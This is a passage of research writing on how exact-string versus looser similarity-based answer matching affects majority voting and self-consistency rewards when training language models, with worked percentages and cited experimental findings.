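A looser metric counts more responses as agreeing. This doesn't change how often the model is wrong, but it can change which answer counts as the most common. Suppose 45% of responses are right, 25% written as a fraction and 20% as a decimal, and 30% share one wrong answer. Under exact string matching, the wrong answer is the most common, and merging the two notations corrects this. Now suppose 40% of responses are right and six different wrong answers have 10% each. A metric that merges five of the wrong answers because their wording is similar gives them a combined 50%, which is more than the right answer has.

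There is evidence for both effects, but only from experiments on selecting answers. Merging equivalent notations slightly raised voting accuracy in Gui and colleagues' experiment, and matching answers by embedding instead of algebra lowered it in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The effect on training has to be inferred. He and colleagues group rewards based on clusters of similar meaning with majority voting, and their theory predicts that both strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer. Looser metrics could also add errors that point in the same direction across prompts. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every prompt, such as confident ones, matched the correct update less well than majority votes did. Mean cosine similarity might have this effect if it consistently favours typical wording, but they didn't test it. The harm could also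 be small, since a learned reward model made errors that were strongly aligned across prompts, yet its update still had a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the correct one.

Before training, a developer could use a few hundred labeled problems to check whether the wrong responses that win under each metric have something in common, such as their length, format or method.
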